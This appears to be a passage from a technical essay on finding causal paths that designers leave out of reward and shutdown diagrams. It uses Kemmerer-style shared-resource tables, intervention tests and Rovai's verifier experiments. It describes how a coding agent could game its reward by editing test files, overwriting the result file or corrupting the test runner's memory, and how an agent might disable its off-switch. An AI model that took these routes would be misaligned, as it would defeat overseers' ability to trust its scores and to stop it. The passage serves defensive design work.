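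$$0.02^4 = 0.00000016,$$

or about one in six million. Designers who test 10,000 attempts will almost certainly see nothing, but over 100 million attempts in training, the robot would break the cable about 16 times. Each success that increases its reward can make the next more likely.

A change to the training data can lead a language model to use a path it had not used before, so the model may not need to discover the path by chance. In *Countdown-Code*, some models cheated only after seeing a few examples of cheating in their training data.

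The longer an agent is deployed, the more chances it has to use an omitted path. Even if it never does so in 1,000 test runs, it might still use the path in 0.3% of runs, which would be about 30 times a day at 10,000 runs a day. Agents that can communicate may also share the paths they find. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, so one agent could use a path that another had found.

Training can make an agent look ahead fewer steps than it runs for. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing earns a reward of 10 per step. The first attempt to influence Bob earns −100 because he objects, but each later attempt earns 100 because he now approves. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 in total and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30.

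Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change. Looking further ahead can also remove an incentive. A recommender system that considers only the next click may gain from clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can account for users losing trust in its recommendations. Designers who lengthen or shorten the planning horizon therefore cannot assume that an unused path will stay unused.

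The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare different models or test conditions, so they do not show how quickly a single system starts using a path it previously ignored. They do give some evidence that designers can close known paths with little effect on an agent's performance, since Thaman's protections prevented most exploits with almost no loss of task success.

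## Methods for finding left-out paths, and their limits

Designers can close a path only once they know about it. They can search for unknown paths by analysis, working out what the reward and shutdown mechanisms consist of, or by experiment, changing what the agent does and checking whether those mechanisms respond.

### Splitting a node into its physical parts

Everitt and colleagues exposed the paths through reward parameters and sensors by splitting one node into several. Designers can refine any reward or shutdown node in the same way:

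1. Ask what physically implements the node, including files, programs, devices and people.
2. Give each of these parts its own node and draw the arrows between them.
3. Go through the agent's actions and ask which parts each action could change. Draw an arrow wherever nobody can rule out an effect.
4. Repeat the procedure for anything that affects the new nodes.

Consider a coding agent that has to repair a program. A test suite checks the program, and the agent's reward is the share of tests that pass. The designers first draw

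$$A \to P \to R \leftarrow T,$$

where $A$ is the agent's actions, $P$ the program, $T$ the test suite and $R$ the reward. No path leads from $A$ to $T$, so Theorem 18 rules out a control incentive on the tests.

The designers then ask what $T$ and $R$ are on the actual computer. The tests are files ($F$) in the agent's working folder. A program called a test runner loads these files and some installed packages ($L$), and it runs the agent's program inside its own process, which has a memory ($M$). The runner compares the program's answers ($B$) with the expected ones and writes the passes and failures to a result file ($O$). A short script reads that file and computes the reward. The refined diagram contains five paths:

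$$\begin{aligned}
&A \to P \to B \to O \to R\\
&A \to F \to O \to R\\
&A \to L \to M \to O \to R\\
&A \to P \to M \to O \to R\\
&A \to O \to R
\end{aligned}$$

The designers want the agent to use the path through $B$, where a better program gives better answers. On the other paths, the agent changes the tests, changes a package the runner depends on, writes a program that interferes with the runner's memory, or writes the result file directly. The original diagram omitted three of these four paths and merged the one through $P$ and $M$ with the intended path.

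The designers can also use the refined diagram to choose repairs. Scoring the program on another machine with a clean copy of the tests and packages, much as Atinafu and Cohen did, removes the arrows from $A$ to $F$, $L$ and $O$. The path through $M$ remains, because the runner still has to run the agent's program. To remove it, the designers can run the program in a separate process that returns only its answers. The agent could still write a program that merely recognises the tests.

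The same questions apply to the operator's stop command, which needs separate nodes for the agent's main process and any background processes the agent has started.

Refinement depends on what the people doing it know. Someone who doesn't realise that the runner and the program share a memory won't draw $M$. Designers might ask an AI system to suggest what they have missed, but *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that such suggestions should not become arrows or otherwise enter the formal analysis until a user approves them. When the diagram is used to conclude that there is no incentive, the risky suggestions are those to delete an arrow, since a superfluous arrow can cause only a false alarm.

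### The search for covert channels

In a closely related search in computer security, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to its owner. Controlling access to files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode data in the bill for its services, and the owner gets a copy. It could also open and close a file that the owner's program tries to open, so that each success or failure conveys one bit. Or it could vary its use of the processor and disk, and the owner could read the message from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

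A program that calls no other program can't leak data in these ways, but Lampson considered total isolation quite impractical. He proposed that designers list every channel and block each one, though he doubted that any rigorous method would find all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

Ten years later, Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, organised the search as a table:

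1. List every resource that more than one process can read or modify, and give each of its attributes a row. A file's size and its lock, for example, get separate rows.
2. Give each operation that a process can carry out a column.
3. Go through the description or code of each operation. Mark R where it reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.
4. Add indirect reads. If one operation reads an attribute that a second operation modifies, the first also indirectly reads whatever the second reads. Repeat until there are no new marks to add.
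5. Examine each row that contains both an R and an M.

Here is the table for the coding agent before any repairs. It leaves out what the agent itself reads, and brackets mark the indirect reads from step 4.

| | Agent edits a file | Agent installs a package | Agent starts a process | Runner runs the tests | Script computes the reward | Operator sends the stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
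| Program | M | | | R | (R) | |
| Test files | M | | | R | (R) | |
| Installed packages | | M | | R | (R) | |
| Result file | M | | | M | R | |
| Running processes | | | M | | | R, M |

The script opens only the result file. But the runner modifies that file after reading the program, the tests and the packages, so the script's output depends on all three. Without step 4, a reviewer could conclude that the agent can't affect the reward by editing a test.

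Designers can't apply the rest of Kemmerer's analysis unchanged. In his setting, a sender and a receiver cooperate, so a channel also requires some way for them to start and coordinate their communication. An agent can affect the script that computes its reward without such coordination. Kemmerer also ignores a channel if the two processes are already allowed to communicate. In the coding example, the agent is allowed to edit the test files and the runner is allowed to read them, but designers still need to find this path.

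The table can also miss paths. Kemmerer warns that a table based on a written description cannot reveal every channel, and recommends repeating the analysis on the finished code. The table above, for example, has no row for the runner's memory, because a description of the system might not mention it. Paths that depend on timing are even harder to find. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, restricts the method to stored attributes. Kemmerer analysed one timing channel by adding a row for the system clock, but he had to work out himself how two processes could use it.

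### Testing for a path by intervention

An experimenter can also look for a path without knowing how it works. A contributor to Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, recalls concluding that a channel exists whenever one process gets a different result because of what another process did. To apply this test to an agent, the experimenter varies its action while holding everything else fixed, as in the leave-one-out procedure, and checks whether the reward or shutdown mechanism changes.

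For the coding agent, the experimenter can have the runner score the same program twice, first in the agent's folder as the agent left it, then in a fresh folder with only the program and the original tests and packages. If the program passes ten out of ten tests in the agent's folder but only six in the fresh one, something other than the program has affected the score. This comparison can't reveal a program that interferes with the runner's memory, since the program would do so in both folders.

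Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables for such tests that the experimenter knows how to measure and set, and making sure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. Using both the contents of the result file and the number of passes recorded in it would break the second rule, because nobody can change the number while holding the contents fixed.

Kenton and colleagues also want to identify agents, which they define as systems that adapt their behaviour to the effects of their actions. They therefore distinguish between changing a variable once and changing its mechanism, the rule that determines how the variable responds to its causes. In their simplest example, a mouse chooses to go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left over many trials, the mouse learns to go left. A rock that happens to block a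 pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe became wider.

An experimenter could use the same idea to find out why a coding agent edits tests. The experimenter changes the scoring so that edits no longer affect reward, then trains the agent again, because a trained policy usually cannot adapt to the change. If the new agent no longer edits tests, this suggests that the original agent edited them because doing so affected its reward.

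*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender system for predicted clicks, and its diagram has no path from users' opinions to that reward. Kenton and colleagues found a hidden path in this proposal by giving mechanisms their own nodes. Developers commonly train the click predictor on data from past users. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the predictor would learn a different rule, and a recommender trained with that predictor would choose different content. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people.

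The proposal may still work if the predictor is built another way, but both versions have the same ordinary diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that designers can trust this kind of incentive analysis only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes. Designers refining a learned reward model therefore have to ask which data shaped it as well as where it runs.

Splitting an agent into parts can hide an incentive. In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action, and another (the actor) uses those predictions to choose actions. If the designers treat only the critic as an agent, with prediction accuracy as its utility, the standard analysis finds no control incentive on the state of the world or the reward. Yet the system as a whole tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues' method correctly identifies two agents, but the single-agent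 theorem doesn't apply to that case. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentives. It is therefore safer to refine the reward and shutdown nodes but also keep a diagram that treats the agent as a whole.

### An experiment with one arrow removed

Rovai (2026), in *Who Verifies the Graph?*, measured what can happen when a causal graph is missing an arrow. He tested CIVeX, a program that decides whether a language-model agent may carry out an action. CIVeX doesn't check the causal graph it relies on, which people supply. If the graph implies that past data are enough to estimate the action's effect, CIVeX calculates a 95% confidence interval for that effect and approves the action if the whole interval is at or above zero.

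Past data can mislead when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. For example, a shop may have offered discounts mainly to customers who were about to buy anyway, which makes a loss-making discount look profitable. When the graph marks such a cause with a two-headed arrow between the action and the outcome, CIVeX runs a randomised experiment if one is available and otherwise does not act.

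Rovai removed only this arrow and tested CIVeX on 1,050 simulated actions at each of several strengths of the hidden cause. At the benchmark's published strength of 2.5, CIVeX approved no harmful actions with the arrow in place. Without it, CIVeX approved about 161 harmful actions, which were 15.3% of all actions tested and 91% of those it approved.

Rovai also tried a randomised check on each approved action. The check compares the estimate from past data with one from a randomised sample and rejects the graph for that action if the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

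| Strength of the hidden cause | Harmful approvals without the arrow, as a share of all actions | Approvals that the randomised check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 of 555 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 547 of 554 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 474 of 474 |
| 2.0 | 1.5% | 201 of 201 |
| 2.5 | 15.3% | 177 of 177 |
| 3.0 | 40.8% | 428 of 428 |

At strengths up to 1.5, leaving out the arrow did no harm and even improved the average result, because CIVeX avoided experiments, which would have lowered it. A designer who tested only this range would have had good reason to think the arrow unnecessary.

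The check flagged every harmful approval, but it detects errors in the graph rather than harm. At a strength of 1.0, it flagged nearly every approval even though none was harmful. Refusing every flagged action at that strength would have lost 98.7% of the beneficial ones. Deciding again with the randomised sample avoided almost all of this loss.

The check also needs an experiment for every approved action, but the benchmark marks a safe experiment as available for only about 71% of actions. When Rovai let the untestable actions go ahead at a strength of 2.5, harmful approvals returned at a rate of 4.3%. He notes that the check fails for irreversible actions, where verification matters most. Designers would face the same problem when testing whether an agent can permanently disable its off-switch. They would have to run the test on a copy of the system, and the copy may lack the path.

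These results come from a synthetic benchmark and a verifier that Rovai built himself. The hidden cause was designed to push estimates in the wrong direction, so the percentages don't show how much damage a missing arrow usually does. The missing arrow also represented a hidden common cause rather than a path from an agent to its off-switch, and CIVeX estimates whether an action is beneficial without estimating whether an agent has an incentive.

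Another of Rovai's experiments comes closer to an omitted path. The action affected an intermediate variable, which affected the outcome, but he reversed the arrow between the action and the intermediate variable, so the graph lacked a real causal path from the action to the outcome. With this graph, CIVeX approved harmful actions in 48.9% of cases and approved no beneficial ones. The randomised check flagged all of these approvals when an experiment was available for each. But when CIVeX used the randomised data to decide again with the same faulty graph, it made the same mistakes. Designers who discover an omitted path therefore also need to check any safeguard that relies on the old diagram.

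### What a clean test result leaves open

With the randomised check in place, Rovai observed no harmful approvals in 1,050 actions at the published strength. If such events occur independently at rate $r$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-r)^{1050}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$r \approx \frac{3}{1050} \approx 0.29\%.$$

The result therefore puts the rate below about 0.29% with 95% confidence, but only for actions sampled in the same way as those in the test. An agent that optimises its reward instead looks for the actions that earn the most, and these may be very rare among the ones a tester would sample.

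Suppose one in 10,000 of the programs the coding agent might write interferes with the test runner and earns full marks. A tester who samples 1,050 programs at random has a 90% chance of finding none of them. If the agent tries 100,000 programs and keeps the highest-scoring one, it is almost certain to find at least one that interferes. The tester can correctly put a low upper bound on the share of such programs, but that bound is little help in predicting what the agent will submit.

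Testers can also search for paths, for instance by training a second agent to change the result file. If that agent succeeds, they have found a path. If it fails, a more skilled later model, or the same agent with more attempts, might still find one. An update to the test runner may also open a path that didn't exist during the test.

### If everything connects to everything

Designers could in principle keep refining the diagram down to the level of physics. The coding agent's background processes use processor time, which affects whether its program finishes a timed test within the limit. They also warm the processor, which may then slow down. The contributor to Multicians concluded that any resource that processes share dynamically is a channel, and Lampson observed that a program can send a message through any nonzero effect on the system's speed, however small. If the designers draw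 every such influence, a path runs from the agent's actions to every part of the reward and shutdown mechanisms, and Theorem 18 can no longer rule anything out. On this view, a diagram shows no incentive only because the designers left some influences out.

One reply is to set a rule for when to stop refining. Lampson's rule was that a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The coding agent's designers could similarly stop when they reach a component they are willing to trust, such as the operating system's file permissions. This makes the work finite and lets a reviewer see where it ended, but it doesn't make the trusted component secure. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to protect a reward process indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

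Designers could also estimate how strong each path is and ignore the weak ones. Kemmerer recommends measuring how many bits per second a channel can carry, then deciding whether to block it, add noise to it or leave it alone. In the design of a secure network device, his method revealed channels with a typical capacity of 20 bits per second and a worst case of 5,000.

However, capacity is a poor measure of danger for a reward or shutdown mechanism. At 20 bits per second, leaking a megabyte of secret data takes more than four days, so a company might accept the risk. But changing "stop" to "continue" takes only one bit. A better measure is how much reward the agent could gain through the path compared with what it would give up to use it, as in the earlier off-switch calculation.

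Even with this measure, ignoring weak paths removes part of the diagrams' appeal, because designers can no longer claim that the agent has no control incentive, only that the incentive is currently too small to act on. A harmless omission can quickly become a serious one. In Rovai's results, harmful approvals rose from zero to 40.8% of actions as the strength of the hidden cause doubled from 1.5 to 3.0.

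A third reply is to state the verdict together with its conditions. For the repaired coding system, the designers could say that the agent has no control incentive on the tests provided that:

- the runner uses copies of the tests and packages that the designers made before the agent started;
- the agent cannot write to the machine that holds these copies and the result file;
- the agent's program runs in a separate process and returns only its answers;
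- nobody changes the copies because of something the agent wrote.

Each condition corresponds to one or more missing arrows, and someone can recheck it whenever the system changes. The last condition covers an engineer who "corrects" a test at the agent's suggestion, a path that file permissions would not block. Everitt and colleagues accept that their three assumptions about reward functions often won't hold completely, but they similarly argue that designers who know about the assumptions can judge each case. They also list broader assumptions behind their results, including that the agent has well-defined action and observation channels.

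Conditional verdicts are a better answer to the objection than the other two replies, because they preserve the theorem and turn the dispute about physics into a list of claims about a particular system. For the timed test, the designers would have to either add the condition that the agent's other processes can't affect the runner's speed, or measure that effect and accept a weaker conclusion. The list includes only conditions that somebody thought of, so the designers would still need to search for new paths.

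When designers can't check a condition, they can draw the doubtful arrow and withhold a verdict until they have better evidence. Rovai's experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks. With the two-headed arrow in place, CIVeX ran 741 experiments for every 1,050 actions and still failed to carry out 28.1% of the beneficial actions, mostly because no safe experiment was available.
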